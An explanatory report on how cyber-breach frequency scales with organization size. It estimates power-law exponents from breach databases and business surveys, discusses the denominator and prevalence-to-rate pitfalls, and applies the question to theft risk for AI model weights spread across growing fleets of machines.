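# How breach frequency grows with organization size and number of machines

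## What it means for breach frequency to scale with size

Large organizations suffer more security breaches than small ones. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) give the usual reasons in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*. A large organization has more points where an attacker can get in, more data to take, and assets that attract more attackers. These reasons don't establish whether an organization ten times larger than another suffers ten times as many breaches, or fewer.

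Insurers need to know how breach frequency grows with firm size in order to price policies. Companies that run large AI models keep copies of each model on a growing number of machines, and they also want to know how fast the risk of theft grows with that number.

### What to count

An incident is an event that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an organization's information, meaning that somebody reads it, alters it or cuts off access to it without permission. A breach is an incident in which information reaches someone not authorized to have it. A flood of junk traffic that knocks a website offline is an incident but usually not a breach.

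Sources differ on where they draw the line between an incident and a breach. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly compilation of cases from almost a hundred contributors, counts a breach only when someone has confirmed the disclosure. Most of the official US definitions in NIST's glossary entry *security incident* are looser and include events that only potentially put a system in jeopardy. Choosing to count incidents or breaches can reverse a comparison between industries. Verizon lists 3,809 incidents in finance and insurance, about two and a half times the 1,492 in healthcare, but it lists more breaches in healthcare (1,438) than in finance and insurance (1,300).

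The incident rate, λ, is the expected number of incidents per organization per year. Calculating it from totals like these requires dividing by the number of organizations that could have had an incident, including those that had none. Prevalence is the share of organizations with at least one incident in a year. If one of ten firms has six incidents in a year, another has one, and the other eight have none, the rate is 0.7 and the prevalence is 20%.

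Severity is how large an incident is, in records or in money. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) notes that an insurer who looked only at amounts paid would be indifferent between two claims of 100 and one claim of 200, but that insurers commonly study the number of claims anyway. For breaches, it is useful to separate frequency from severity because organization size can affect them quite differently. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008) found that the largest losses of personal records at organizations of each size grew about twentyfold for a tenfold increase in staff. That result concerns the worst breaches, and it would hold even if large organizations had no more breaches than small ones.

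### The scaling exponent

The simplest way to write down how the rate depends on size is a power law:

λ = a·s^β

Here s is the size of the organization, a is a constant that sets the general level, and β is the scaling exponent. Multiplying the size by ten multiplies the rate by 10^β, whatever the starting size. Dividing both sides by s gives the number of incidents per unit of size, such as per employee, which is proportional to s^(β−1).

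If β = 0.6, an organization ten times larger has about 4 times as many incidents (10^0.6), but about 60% fewer per employee (10^(−0.4) ≈ 0.4). So it can be true of the same data that large organizations have more breaches and that they have fewer for their size.

| β | Incidents at 10 times the size | Incidents per unit of size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the same | 90% fewer |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 80% fewer |
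| 0.6 | 4 times | 60% fewer |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 37% fewer |
| 1 | 10 times | the same |
| 1.2 | 16 times | 58% more |

A relation is sublinear when β is below 1, linear when β equals 1, and superlinear when β is above 1. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) gives examples of all three in cities: infrastructure grows more slowly than population, water and electricity consumption grow roughly in proportion to it, and economic output grows faster. Published exponents for breach frequency run from near 0 to about 0.8.

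Linear scaling is a useful benchmark because it is what independence would produce. If a firm consisted of identical offices, each with its own network, and attackers hit them independently and at the same rate, ten times the offices would mean ten times the incidents. If incidents are counted accurately, an exponent below 1 means that at least one of these assumptions is false. Perhaps the larger firm can afford a better security team, or perhaps its offices share a common cause of failure, such as one administrator's password, whose theft exposes all of them but counts as a single incident.

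### Reading the exponent off two points

Taking logarithms turns the power law into ln λ = ln a + β·ln s. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope β, and two points are enough to find a slope:

β = ln(λ₂/λ₁) / ln(s₂/s₁)

The numbers in these worked examples are invented. Suppose firms with 100 employees average 0.05 incidents a year and firms with 10,000 employees average 0.8. The larger firms have 100 times as many employees and 16 times as many incidents, so β = ln 16 / ln 100 = 2.77/4.61 = 0.60.

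Many sources publish figures for only a few size bands, so the exponent often has to be estimated from just two of them. The estimate is very unreliable when the two bands are close in size. *Tomography of scaling* (Barthelemy, 2019) derives the error for pairs of cities, and the same algebra applies to firms. If chance or bad data inflates the larger firm's breach rate by a fraction η, the estimated exponent is too high by ln(1+η)/ln(s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the smaller and larger firms. For example, if the true exponent is 0.6 and the larger firm's rate is 20% too high, the estimate is 0.86 for firms that differ in size by a factor of 2, 0.68 for a factor of 10, and 0.63 for a factor of 1,000. In Barthelemy's test on incomes in British cities, most pairs gave an exponent within 0.1 of the overall value only once one city was about a hundred times larger than the other.

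Two points also cannot show whether the relation is a power law. If the rate climbs steeply among small firms and then levels off among larger ones, the formula still returns a single slope between the two, which describes neither group.

### From percentages to rates

Many sources report prevalence, the share of firms that had any incident, but not the rate, which is how many incidents firms had. Prevalence is easier to establish and to model. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) reports better results when modeling whether incidents occurred than when modeling how many occurred, and attributes the gap to the counts being mostly zeros with a few very high values.

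Prevalence converts to a rate under one assumption. If incidents arrive independently of one another at a steady rate λ, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ). The prevalence p is whatever remains, so p = 1 − e^(−λ), and therefore

λ = −ln(1 − p)

*Population processes in cyber system variability* (Mangel, Brown and colleagues, 2022) uses this relation to convert between the probability that a computer changes state in a day and the underlying rate. For a question that covers several years, one divides the result by the number of years.

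The conversion makes little difference at low prevalence, where 2% becomes 0.0202 incidents a year, but 60% becomes 0.92 and 95% becomes 3.0. Second and third incidents in a year raise the rate but not the prevalence, and large firms have more of these repeats, so putting percentages straight into the two-point formula gives an exponent that is too low. In each row of the next table, the large firms are ten times the size of the small ones, and the true exponent is 0.6.

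| Rate, small firms | Rate, large firms | Prevalence, small firms | Prevalence, large firms | Exponent from the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 1.0% | 3.9% | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 18% | 55% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 4 | 63% | 98% | 0.19 |

The shortcut is harmless when incidents are rare, but it hides most of the effect of size when they are common. A reader of the last row might then conclude that large firms are hardly worse off than small ones.

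The conversion is very sensitive near 100%. A prevalence of 95% corresponds to 3.0 incidents a year and one of 98% to 3.9, and a modest survey could easily produce that difference by chance. The assumption that incidents are independent is also doubtful. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that the number of large hacking breaches per period varies more than it would if they were independent. Individual firms probably differ in the same way, since some are careless or attractive to attackers year after year. Data in *Loss Data Analytics* show how large the resulting error can be, though they come from a property insurance fund and have nothing to do with computers. In 2010, 36.3% of the fund's 1,110 policyholders made at least one claim. The formula converts that to 0.45 claims per policyholder, but the true average was 1.24, and a single policyholder accounted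 for 239 claims.

Clustering of this kind also lowers the exponent. If prevalence is 20% among small firms and 60% among firms ten times larger, the raw percentages give β = 0.48, and the conversion raises it to 0.61. The conversion assumes that incidents are independent, so that the variance of the counts equals their mean, λ. If the counts instead follow a negative binomial distribution (a standard model for clustered counts) with variance λ + λ², the same percentages correspond to rates of 0.25 and 1.5, and β is 0.78. The converted exponent is therefore better than the raw one, but it is still too low if incidents cluster to a similar degree in large and small firms.

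### Which size?

An organization's size is usually measured by its staff, revenue, market value, number of machines or number of sites. Wheatley and colleagues used market value as a proxy for the number of ways into an organization and the amount of data inside. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* used the number of employees, partly because it correlates well with other measures of size.

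Two measures can correlate very well without growing in proportion, and then they have different exponents. Watanabe, Takayasu and Takayasu (2012), in *Relations between allometric scalings and fluctuations in complex systems*, found that sales across 529,291 Japanese firms grow as the number of employees to the power 1.3, so a firm with ten times the staff typically has twenty times the sales. Kobayashi, Takayasu and colleagues (2018), in *Asymmetric Influence of Employees and Trading Partners on Company's Sales*, put the power at 1.2 in a larger set of Japanese firms. But Zhang, Kempes and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies*, found that sales grow more slowly than assets in both American and Chinese listed companies.

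The same firms can have different, equally correct breach exponents depending on whether size is measured by revenue or staff. Suppose the incident rate grows as revenue to the power 0.5, and revenue grows as staff to the power 1.3. The incident rate then grows as staff to the power 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65. Ten times the revenue brings 3.2 times the incidents, while ten times the staff brings 4.5 times.

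Multiplying exponents this way is only a rough guide for translating published results into a common measure, because real firms scatter widely around the average line. In data from Watanabe and colleagues, for example, sales grew as staff to the power 0.9 among firms with equal numbers of business partners. Inverting that relation predicts that staff should grow as sales to the power 1.1, but when they fitted staff against sales directly, they got 0.7.

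The boundary of the organization also matters, because a parent company and its subsidiaries can be counted as one victim or many. Studies of cities have the same problem with suburbs. Barthelemy cites British work in which the definition of a city determined whether some exponents were above or below 1. Machine and site counts are even less closely tied to financial measures of size. A supermarket chain and a software company with equal revenue may have very different numbers of machines and sites.

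### Model weights and fleets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. According to RAND (2024), a US research organization, a thief who copied them would need only enough computing power and the model's architecture to run the model, and the weights may reveal the architecture. A fleet is all the machines on which one operator runs a model, with each group of machines holding a copy of the weights. A copy needs a group of machines because one server typically holds eight of the processors that run such models, and it takes several servers to serve a large model effectively, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025). Machines, copies and sites are therefore different measures of a fleet's size.

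Fleets are spreading and growing. *CloakLM* (2026) describes models running on rented processors, in shared data centres and across distant locations, with the same weights in place for millions of requests. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, partly through better hardware, and computing capacity 2.6-fold. Severity hardly varies because the theft of one complete copy is a total loss, so we mainly need to estimate frequency, but there is almost no direct evidence to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, though RAND had already counted one or perhaps two leaks of leading models. This makes it appealing to borrow the exponent, β, from ordinary breaches. If β were 1, a fleet ten times larger would face ten times as many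 expected thefts a year. If β were 0.6, it would face about four times as many, and if β were 0, it would face the same number.

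## Estimating the exponent from public breach records

Breach notification laws, company filings, lawsuits and news reports put thousands of incidents on the public record every year. Several organizations collect them into databases that name the victims, so a researcher can look up how large each victim was. But these databases omit firms without an incident. To estimate the scaling exponent β, the researcher therefore also needs a list of all the firms that could have been victims, so that their sizes can be compared with those of the actual victims.

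### Comparing victims with all firms

The number of incidents at firms of a given size is the number of such firms multiplied by their incident rate. Turning this around gives the rate, up to a constant:

λ(s) ∝ (share of incidents that hit firms of size s) / (share of firms that have size s)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 firms have revenue of $10 million, 100 firms have revenue of $1 billion, and each group has 45 incidents in a year. Dividing each group's share of incidents by its share of firms gives 50% / 90% = 0.56 for the small firms and 50% / 10% = 5 for the large ones. The large firms therefore have 9 times the incident rate at 100 times the size, so β = ln 9 / ln 100 = 0.48. Someone who looked only at the incident counts might conclude that size makes no difference.

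The calculation uses only shares, so the method works even if the database misses most incidents, as long as it misses the same fraction at every size. If incidents at small firms are less likely to become public, the estimated exponent is too high. The choice of the list of firms matters just as much, and using a different one with the same incident database can change the exponent from 0.5 to 0.1.

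### Listed companies, by market value

Wheatley and colleagues merged two large public breach databases and searched them for 4,950 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the American Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. Between 2006 and 2015 they found 735 incidents at 400 of these companies, or roughly 0.016 per company per year. Nine of the ten largest companies had at least one incident. Bank of America had 8 and HSBC 17.

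For victims they used the market value on the day before the incident, to exclude any later fall in the share price, and for the other companies they used the value on June 1, 2014. They then fitted a lognormal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm of size) to each list. A company with 17 incidents appears 17 times in the list of victims, so the result is a rate and does not flatten the way prevalence does.

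The last step was to divide the density of victims by the density of all companies at each size. On logarithmic axes, this ratio rises roughly in a straight line with slope 0.6 for market values between $100 million and $100 billion. Using plain histograms instead of the fitted curves gave about the same slope. At this slope, a company worth $100 billion would have about 63 times as many incidents as one worth $100 million.

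Readers can check the slope from the published fits, though the study does not report this calculation. The natural logarithm of market value has a mean of 20.3 and a standard deviation of 2.1 for all companies, and 23.6 and 2.5 for victims. Dividing one lognormal density by the other and differentiating gives the local exponent at x = ln s:

β(x) = (x − 20.3)/2.1² − (x − 23.6)/2.5²

The exponent is 0.40 at $10^8 and 0.86 at $10^11, and it averages 0.63 in between. The increase may not be real, because two lognormal curves produce it whenever victims' sizes are more spread out than other companies' sizes. But it is still a reason not to apply an exponent of 0.6 to companies far outside this range.

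If we treat the incidents as independent, the published standard errors imply an uncertainty of only about 0.04 in the average slope. The different valuation dates could matter more. Wheatley and colleagues adjusted for inflation, but share prices can move much further than consumer prices. If a typical victim's market value doubled between its incident and June 2014, they recorded victims at half their June 2014 value, which makes the slope too low by ln 2 / 2.5² ≈ 0.11.

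Differences between industries also complicate the estimate. The study found frequent but small breaches in finance and consumer services, which serve customers at many branches and shops, and rare but large ones in basic industries. If finance companies also tend to be larger than average, part of the 0.6 exponent is an effect of industry. Wheatley and colleagues recognized this but had too few incidents to estimate the effects of size and industry together.

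### Two explanations for 0.6

Wheatley and colleagues interpret the exponent geometrically, suggesting that incidents scale with a firm's "risk surface". A solid object of volume c has a surface proportional to c^(2/3), and in d dimensions the exponent is (d−1)/d, so an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to d = 2.5. This helps illustrate why a firm's exposure might grow more slowly than the firm, but no measured exponent from 0 up to 1 could contradict it, because each corresponds to some d (0.8, for example, gives d = 5).

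Their other explanation is based on the observation that attackers usually break into only part of a company. Sony, for example, had a breach of its PlayStation Network in 2011 and a separate one at its film studio in 2014. Earlier research on firm structure found that the number of sub-units grows as s^(1/3) and the size of the largest as s^(2/3). If the chance of an incident is proportional to the size of the largest sub-unit, β should be about 0.67, which is close to what they measured.

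This explanation's definite prediction depends on ignoring all the other sub-units. β is 1 if attackers hit every sub-unit in proportion to its size, because the sub-units add up to the whole firm, and 1/3 if they hit every sub-unit equally often. Wheatley and colleagues call the connection simplistic and accept that the number of sub-units may also matter.

### Exponents that describe severity

The same study has a second exponent, 0.66, which is easy to confuse with the first but describes how the size of large breaches grows with a company's market value. Using 298 breaches of more than 1,000 records each, Wheatley and colleagues estimated that the 90th percentile of records lost grows as s^0.66, where s is market value, up to $10^10 and then levels off. It is unclear which percentile the 0.66 slope belongs to, because the chart's caption gives 0.66 for the 30th percentile and 0.18 for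 the 90th, the reverse of the main text.

The number of records a company can expect to lose per year is its breach frequency multiplied by the average breach size. If the text is right and the whole distribution of breach sizes shifts upward as s^0.66, expected losses grow as s^(0.6 + 0.66), or s^1.26. Total losses can therefore grow faster than company size, even though the number of breaches grows more slowly.

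*Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* fitted the 99th percentile of records lost against organization size at 269 universities (counting students as well as staff) and 105 listed companies. The twentyfold growth of the largest losses corresponds to an even larger exponent, 1.3. This is not evidence that breaches become disproportionately frequent at large organizations, because every organization in the study had lost records. Without those that lost none, the data cannot show how often breaches happen at any size.

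### All firms, by revenue

The Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, uses a much larger commercial database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents. Its *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) covers 2008 to 2024 and sorts the victims into six tiers by annual revenue. The number of firms in each tier comes from the business-data company Dun & Bradstreet.

One of its charts gives a multiple for each tier, which Cyentia describes as the number of incidents compared with the number of organizations. The figures make sense as a tier's share of incidents divided by its share of firms, which is the ratio in the formula above. A multiple of 77 then means that firms in the tier have 77 times the average incident rate. The multiple cannot be incidents per firm. It is 0.53 for the smallest firms, and the database gains only about 12,000 incidents a year, so there would have to be fewer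 than 23,000 such firms, which is too few.

| Annual revenue | Multiple, 2009 | Multiple, latest | Implied change in incidents per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $10M | 0.24 | 0.53 | 15 times |
| $10M to $100M | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9 times |
| $100M to $1B | 17 | 7.2 | 2.8 times |
| $1B to $10B | 110 | 32 | 1.9 times |
| $10B to $100B | 530 | 77 | about the same |
| More than $100B | 3,600 | 620 | 1.1 times |

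Cyentia publishes no exponents, so the ones that follow are the author's own arithmetic on its figures. The lowest and highest tiers are open-ended and have no obvious typical size, which leaves four closed tiers. If firms are spread out similarly within each tier, neighboring tiers are a factor of 10 apart, and the lowest and highest of the four are a factor of 1,000 apart. The exponent is then

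- ln(530/1.6) / ln 1,000 = 0.84 in 2009, and
- ln(77/2.1) / ln 1,000 = 0.52 in the latest data.

Fitting a line through all four tiers gives nearly the same values, 0.84 and 0.53. The more recent value is less certain because incidents often take months or years to reach the public record, and Cyentia warns that this lag can cause large swings at the end of the series.

The exponent also changes with firm size. In 2009 the exponent between neighboring tiers fell from 1.03 among the smaller firms to 0.68 among the larger ones. In the latest data it is 0.54, then 0.65, then 0.38 as size increases. The lognormal fits of Wheatley and colleagues instead become steeper with size. Neither dataset gives much support for a single power law that holds from small businesses to the largest corporations, so it's safer to read each exponent as an average over a stated range.

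### Why the exponent fell

A falling exponent could mean that large firms became safer or that small firms became less safe. We can't tell which from the multiples alone, because they only compare each tier with the average. But Cyentia reports that the number of incidents rose from about 450 a quarter to about 3,000, or 6.7-fold. Multiplying each tier's change by 6.7 gives the last column of the table, on the rough assumption that the number of firms stayed constant.

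By this estimate, the rate of publicly known incidents hardly changed at firms with more than $10 billion in revenue, but rose about ninefold at firms with $10 million to $100 million. So most of the fall in the exponent comes from the small firms. Cyentia says its data don't show the causes, but offers some guesses. More criminals may have moved toward easier targets, or small firms may have adopted digital systems faster than they learned to defend them. Large firms, meanwhile, had bigger security budgets and more pressure from regulators. A larger share of incidents at small firms may also have become public.

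Cyentia's separate estimates of the yearly chance of an incident point in the same direction, but the study reports them inconsistently. In its key findings, the chance more than doubles for firms with less than $1 billion in revenue and falls by 50% for those with more than $100 billion. In the main text, the doubling applies to firms below $100 million and the fall is one third.

### An earlier claim of linear scaling

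Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) concluded that each tenfold increase in revenue brings roughly a tenfold increase in the frequency of incidents. That would make β equal to 1. The study's own figures, which cover US firms from 2009 to 2019, don't support this:

| Annual revenue | Yearly chance of at least one incident | Converted to incidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1M to $10M | 0.06% | 0.0006 |
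| $10M to $100M | 0.39% | 0.0039 |
| $100M to $1B | 2.3% | 0.023 |
| $1B to $10B | 11.7% | 0.12 |
| $10B to $100B | 25.5% | 0.29 |
| More than $100B | 89.3% | 2.2 |

The percentages increase at most 6.5-fold from one tier to the next, and only 2.2-fold from the fourth to the fifth. The last column shows the percentages converted to rates with λ = −ln(1 − p). Over the same four tiers as before, from $10 million to $100 billion, these rates give an exponent of 0.63, still far from 1.

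Here there is also a way to avoid the conversion's assumption of independence. Cyentia published the chance of at least two incidents in a year, at least three, and so on up to ten. The expected number of incidents is the sum of these chances:

E(N) = P(N ≥ 1) + P(N ≥ 2) + P(N ≥ 3) + …

Cyentia doesn't report the chances of at least six, seven, eight or nine incidents, but using the chance of ten or more for each gives a minimum for the sum. For firms with $10 million to $100 million in revenue, the sum is at least 0.0063 incidents a year, compared with 0.0039 from the conversion. For firms with $10 billion to $100 billion, it is at least 0.86, compared with 0.29. Repeat incidents are much more common than they would be if incidents were independent, especially at large firms. Counting them raises the exponent from 0.63 to about 0.7.

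The 2020 study also compares companies within the Fortune 1000, a published list of the 1,000 largest US companies by revenue, so the number of firms doesn't have to be estimated. In an average year, 45.5% of the top 250 had at least one publicly known incident, compared with 10.5% of the bottom 250. Adding up the chances of repeat incidents as before gives at least 1.9 incidents a year for the top group and 0.26 for the bottom one. Cyentia gives no typical revenue for each group, so these figures don't yield an exponent, but they show that the effect of size doesn't depend on a doubtful count of small businesses.

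### When the denominator contains only victims

The 2025 study has a second chart comparing revenue tiers, in an appendix, and it seems to contradict the first. It gives the probability of at least one incident in a year relative to the median organization:

| Annual revenue | Relative probability |
|---|---|
| Less than $10M | 0.60 |
| $10M to $100M | 0.67 |
| $100M to $1B | 0.80 |
| $1B to $10B | 1.20 |
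| $10B to $100B | 2.49 |
| More than $100B | 3.46 |

Here the largest firms are about 6 times as likely to have an incident as the smallest, but in the first chart they have nearly 1,200 times as many incidents per firm. The exponent over the four closed tiers is ln(2.49/0.67) / ln 1,000 = 0.19, compared with 0.52. Converting the probabilities to rates would raise the 0.19 only slightly.

According to its method appendix, Cyentia estimates probabilities by dividing by "the total number of organizations that exist in our historical incident database". That database includes only firms with at least one publicly known incident, so the denominator omits firms that never had one, most of which are small.

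Restricting the denominator in this way changes what the percentage means. It becomes the probability of an incident this year given that the firm had at least one at some point in the T years that the database covers. A firm with an incident this year automatically satisfies the condition, so the conditional probability is simply one probability divided by the other:

P(incident this year | at least one in T years) = (1 − e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λT))

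With q = e^(−λ), the right-hand side equals 1/(1 + q + q² + … + q^(T−1)). The sum has T terms, none larger than 1, so the probability is at least 1/T, however safe the firm is. This makes sense because a firm with a single incident in T years is equally likely to have had it in any of them.

For the 17 years from 2008 to 2024, the formula's minimum is 1/17, or 5.9%. If a small firm averages 0.001 incidents a year and a large one averages 0.5, their true chances of an incident in a given year are 0.1% and 39%, almost 400 times apart. Among firms in the database, the formula gives 5.9% and 39%, only about 7 times apart. The large firm's figure barely changes because nearly every firm like it has an incident within 17 years, but the small firm's figure is almost 60 times too high.

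### Testing the explanation

Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2022) provides a way to check this, since it gives estimates for 2012 to 2021 using both denominators. Its lower bound divides by all registered US firms, and its upper bound divides by the firms in the incident database. The last column below is this report's own calculation, which treats the figures for all firms as true and applies the formula with T = 10.

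| Annual revenue | All registered US firms | Firms in the database | Predicted for firms in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10M to $100M | 0.46% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| $100M to $1B | 2.2% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| $1B to $10B | 6.6% | 17.0% | 13.3% |
| $10B to $100B | 14.2% | 21.9% | 18.1% |
| More than $100B | 29.3% | 29.3% | 30.2% |

The formula reproduces almost all of the flattening. The published figures for the smaller tiers are just above the 10% floor, and in the top tier, where almost every firm has had an incident, the two denominators give the same result. Over the four closed tiers, after converting to rates, the exponent is 0.51 when the denominator is all registered firms and 0.10 when it is the firms in the database. The formula gives 0.09 for the second case.

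In the lower four tiers, the published figures are somewhat higher than the formula predicts. The formula gives every firm in a tier the same rate, so one would expect this gap if some firms have repeated incidents while others in the same tier have almost none.

Solving the formula for the true rates is unreliable because, near the floor, a tiny change in the percentage corresponds to a huge change in the rate. A percentage of 11.5% implies 0.033 incidents a year for firms with $10 million to $100 million in revenue, about 7 times the figure for all registered firms.

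### Which denominator is better?

Cyentia prefers to use the firms in its database as the denominator because nobody has a reliable count of active firms worldwide, and some registered firms may hardly use computers or may have no duty to disclose an incident. It also argues that firms prone to future incidents have probably had one already, and that an estimate that errs on the high side suits risk management. In the 2022 study, Cyentia acknowledges that using this denominator probably overestimates the risk, and it places the true figure somewhere between the two estimates.

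The restricted denominator is a poor choice for measuring the effect of size, because the overestimate is about 25-fold for the smallest firms in the 2022 table and disappears for the largest. It may be reasonable for a company that has already had an incident and wants to know its chance of another.

The all-firms denominator has the opposite weakness because it may include many small firms that could never appear in the database. If so, the rate among the remaining small firms is higher and the true exponent is lower than 0.51. But for the exponent to be as low as 0.10, only about one in 16 registered firms with $10 million to $100 million in revenue could be capable of having a recorded incident, compared with every firm with $10 billion to $100 billion. Very few businesses with tens of millions in revenue can operate without computers, so the exponent is probably much closer to 0.5 than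 to 0.1, unless incidents at such firms rarely become public.

Even with a consistent denominator, the estimates differ between studies. Cyentia put the yearly chance of an incident for US firms with $10 billion to $100 billion in revenue at 25.5% in its 2020 study and 14.2% in its 2022 study, although the periods covered overlap by about eight years. Between the two studies, the database had grown and Cyentia had switched from averaging over 12-month windows to fitting a statistical model. An exponent estimated from these records is therefore uncertain by at least 0.1, even before correcting for unreported incidents.

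The next table collects the estimates. Apart from the 0.6, they all use the four revenue tiers from $10 million to $100 billion.

| Source | Period | Denominator | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and colleagues | 2006–2015 | All listed companies, by market value | 0.6 |
| Cyentia Institute, 2020 study | 2009–2019 | All US firms | 0.63, or about 0.7 with repeat incidents |
| Cyentia Institute, 2022 study | 2012–2021 | All registered US firms | 0.51 |
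| Cyentia Institute, 2022 study | 2012–2021 | Firms in the database | 0.10 |
| Cyentia Institute, 2025 study | 2009 | All firms | 0.84 |
| Cyentia Institute, 2025 study | Latest | All firms | 0.52 |
| Cyentia Institute, 2025 study | 2008–2024 | Firms in the database | 0.19 |

The estimated exponents range from about 0.5 to 0.85 when the denominator includes all firms, so a tenfold increase in size means between 3 and 7 times as many publicly known incidents. The two low values come from dividing by victims only.

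### How to tell which denominator a figure uses

Sources often give incident probabilities without stating which organizations they cover. The web page for Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts a typical organization's yearly chance of a significant incident at over 9%, without mentioning that the estimate covers only organizations in the database. Newer releases also omit the alternative estimate for all firms. Cyentia Institute's *Could we have multiple security incidents in a single year?* (2025) updates the 2022 table of probabilities but drops this lower bound, for reasons not given in the post.

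The method section is the first place to check which organizations a study counts in its denominator. One publication can use more than one denominator. The 2025 study uses all firms for its revenue-tier multiples but only firms in the database for its probabilities.

If a study has no method section, a yearly probability for the smallest firms close to 1 divided by the number of years of data suggests that the denominator contains only victims. In Cyentia's estimates for all firms, by contrast, firms with $10 million to $100 million in revenue have a yearly probability below 0.5%. A small gap between revenue tiers can also be a sign of a victims-only denominator. In the 2022 study, firms above $100 billion in revenue are 64 times as likely to have an incident as those with $10 million to $100 million when the denominator includes all firms, but only 2.5 times as likely when it includes only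 victims.

Some figures have no denominator. The 2025 study reports that firms with less than $100 million in revenue have the largest share of incidents, but this is mainly because there are so many such firms. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* likewise counts breaches by industry without dividing by the number of organizations. Such counts can show where incidents happen, but not how the rate changes with size.

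The 9.3% annual probability of a significant incident cannot be the share of all firms with a publicly known incident. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* puts the number of US firms at about 6 million, so a 9.3% rate would mean about 560,000 victims a year in the United States alone. Cyentia's database gains about 12,000 incidents a year from all countries.

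## Estimating the exponent from surveys of businesses

In a random-sample survey, interviewers ask firms with and without incidents the same questions. All the firms that answer form the denominator, which breach databases lack.

Surveys also capture incidents that never became public. In Canada, only 13% of businesses affected by a cyber security incident reported one to the police, according to Statistics Canada's *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024). The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology runs a similar survey every year, and its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) estimates that 612,000 businesses had a breach or attack within 12 months. That is about 50 times the number of incidents worldwide that Cyentia adds to its database each year.

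### The UK survey

The polling company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses for DSIT between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. It drew them at random from a commercial business database, aimed for extra interviews with medium and large businesses, and weighted the answers to match the UK business population. A business with many sites counts once. The survey leaves out sole traders, most public bodies, and businesses with no computers or online presence.

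DSIT publishes prevalence by number of staff. The table adds the geometric midpoint of each size band (the square root of the product of its limits) and converts prevalence p to a rate λ = −ln(1 − p).

| Staff | Respondents | Midpoint | Any breach or attack in 12 months | Converted to incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro, 1 to 9 | 1,154 | 3 | 42% | 0.54 |
| Small, 10 to 49 | 507 | 22 | 46% | 0.62 |
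| Medium, 50 to 249 | 296 | 112 | 65% | 1.05 |
| Large, 250 or more | 155 | none | 69% | 1.17 |

The top band is open-ended, so the longest usable comparison is from micro to medium:

β = ln(1.05/0.54) / ln(112/3) ≈ 0.18

The author calculated this exponent, like all the others in this section, from published percentages. It means that businesses with ten times the staff have only 1.5 times the incidents. DSIT's margins of error for the two size bands make the exponent uncertain by about ±0.05. The exponent also varies with size, from 0.06 between micro and small businesses to 0.33 between small and medium ones.

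### Why the 0.18 is fragile

The survey mostly counts attempted fraud by email. It includes attempts that did not get past a firm's defenses as breaches or attacks, and it counts phishing whenever staff received fraudulent emails or arrived at fraudulent websites. Among affected businesses, 88% had phishing and 51% had only phishing. Only 19% had any negative outcome, such as losing money or access to files.

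Phishing also violates the conversion's assumption that incidents are independent. Of the affected businesses, 19% had one breach or attack in the year, 27% had more than one but less than one a month, 22% had about one a month, and 29% had at least one a week. Taking the lowest count consistent with each answer (1, 2, 12 and 52) gives an average of about 18 per affected business, or 8 per business overall, compared with 0.56 from the conversion.

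The exponent depends heavily on how one allows for this clustering. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution with variance λ + 6λ² in every size band, which is enough clustering to produce an average of about 8, then the 42% and 65% correspond to about 4 attacks a year at a micro business and 90 at a medium one, and β is about 0.85. The published percentages are not evidence for 0.18 over 0.85. The higher figure is not absurd for phishing attempts, which probably increase with the number of mailboxes. One large business told the interviewers that it blocked over 1,000 phishing attempts a week.

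Firms can also report only the attacks they notice, and DSIT warns that the lower figures for micro and small businesses may reflect weaker monitoring. In Spain, according to the statistics office INE, the share of firms with a system for detecting suspicious activity rises from 34% among those with 10 to 49 staff to 82% among those with 250 or more, a factor of 2.4. The converted UK rate rises by a factor of 1.9 between the same two size bands. If firms discovered attacks only through such systems, detection alone could account for the whole UK difference. It probably accounts for less, since an employee can recognize a phishing email without a monitoring system.

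### Does a tighter definition steepen the gradient?

The survey has a narrower category, cyber crime, which excludes accidental breaches and attacks that software stopped. Phishing counts only if someone engaged with the message, for example by opening an attachment, or if the message targeted that organization specifically. To avoid counting one incident twice, the interviewers ask about ransomware first and phishing last, and tell respondents to leave out incidents they have already mentioned.

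Cyber crime affected 17% of micro, 24% of small, 41% of medium and 48% of large businesses. From micro to medium, the exponent is 0.29, compared with 0.18 for all breaches and attacks. The same firms answered both sets of questions, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But 93% of the victims had phishing crimes, and clustering is still severe. DSIT's estimate of 5.19 million cyber crimes averages 3.7 per business, while the conversion gives 0.21.

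Clustering is much weaker once phishing is removed. DSIT estimates about 70,000 non-phishing cyber crimes, or 0.05 per business, while the conversion gives 0.03. DSIT reports few of the narrower categories separately for micro and small businesses, so the next table compares large businesses with all businesses, 97% of which are micro or small. The last column is the ratio of the converted rates.

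| Category | All | Medium | Large | Large compared with all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 43% | 65% | 69% | 2.1 times |
| Phishing, including attempts | 38% | 60% | 63% | 2.1 times |
| Any cyber crime | 19% | 41% | 48% | 3.1 times |
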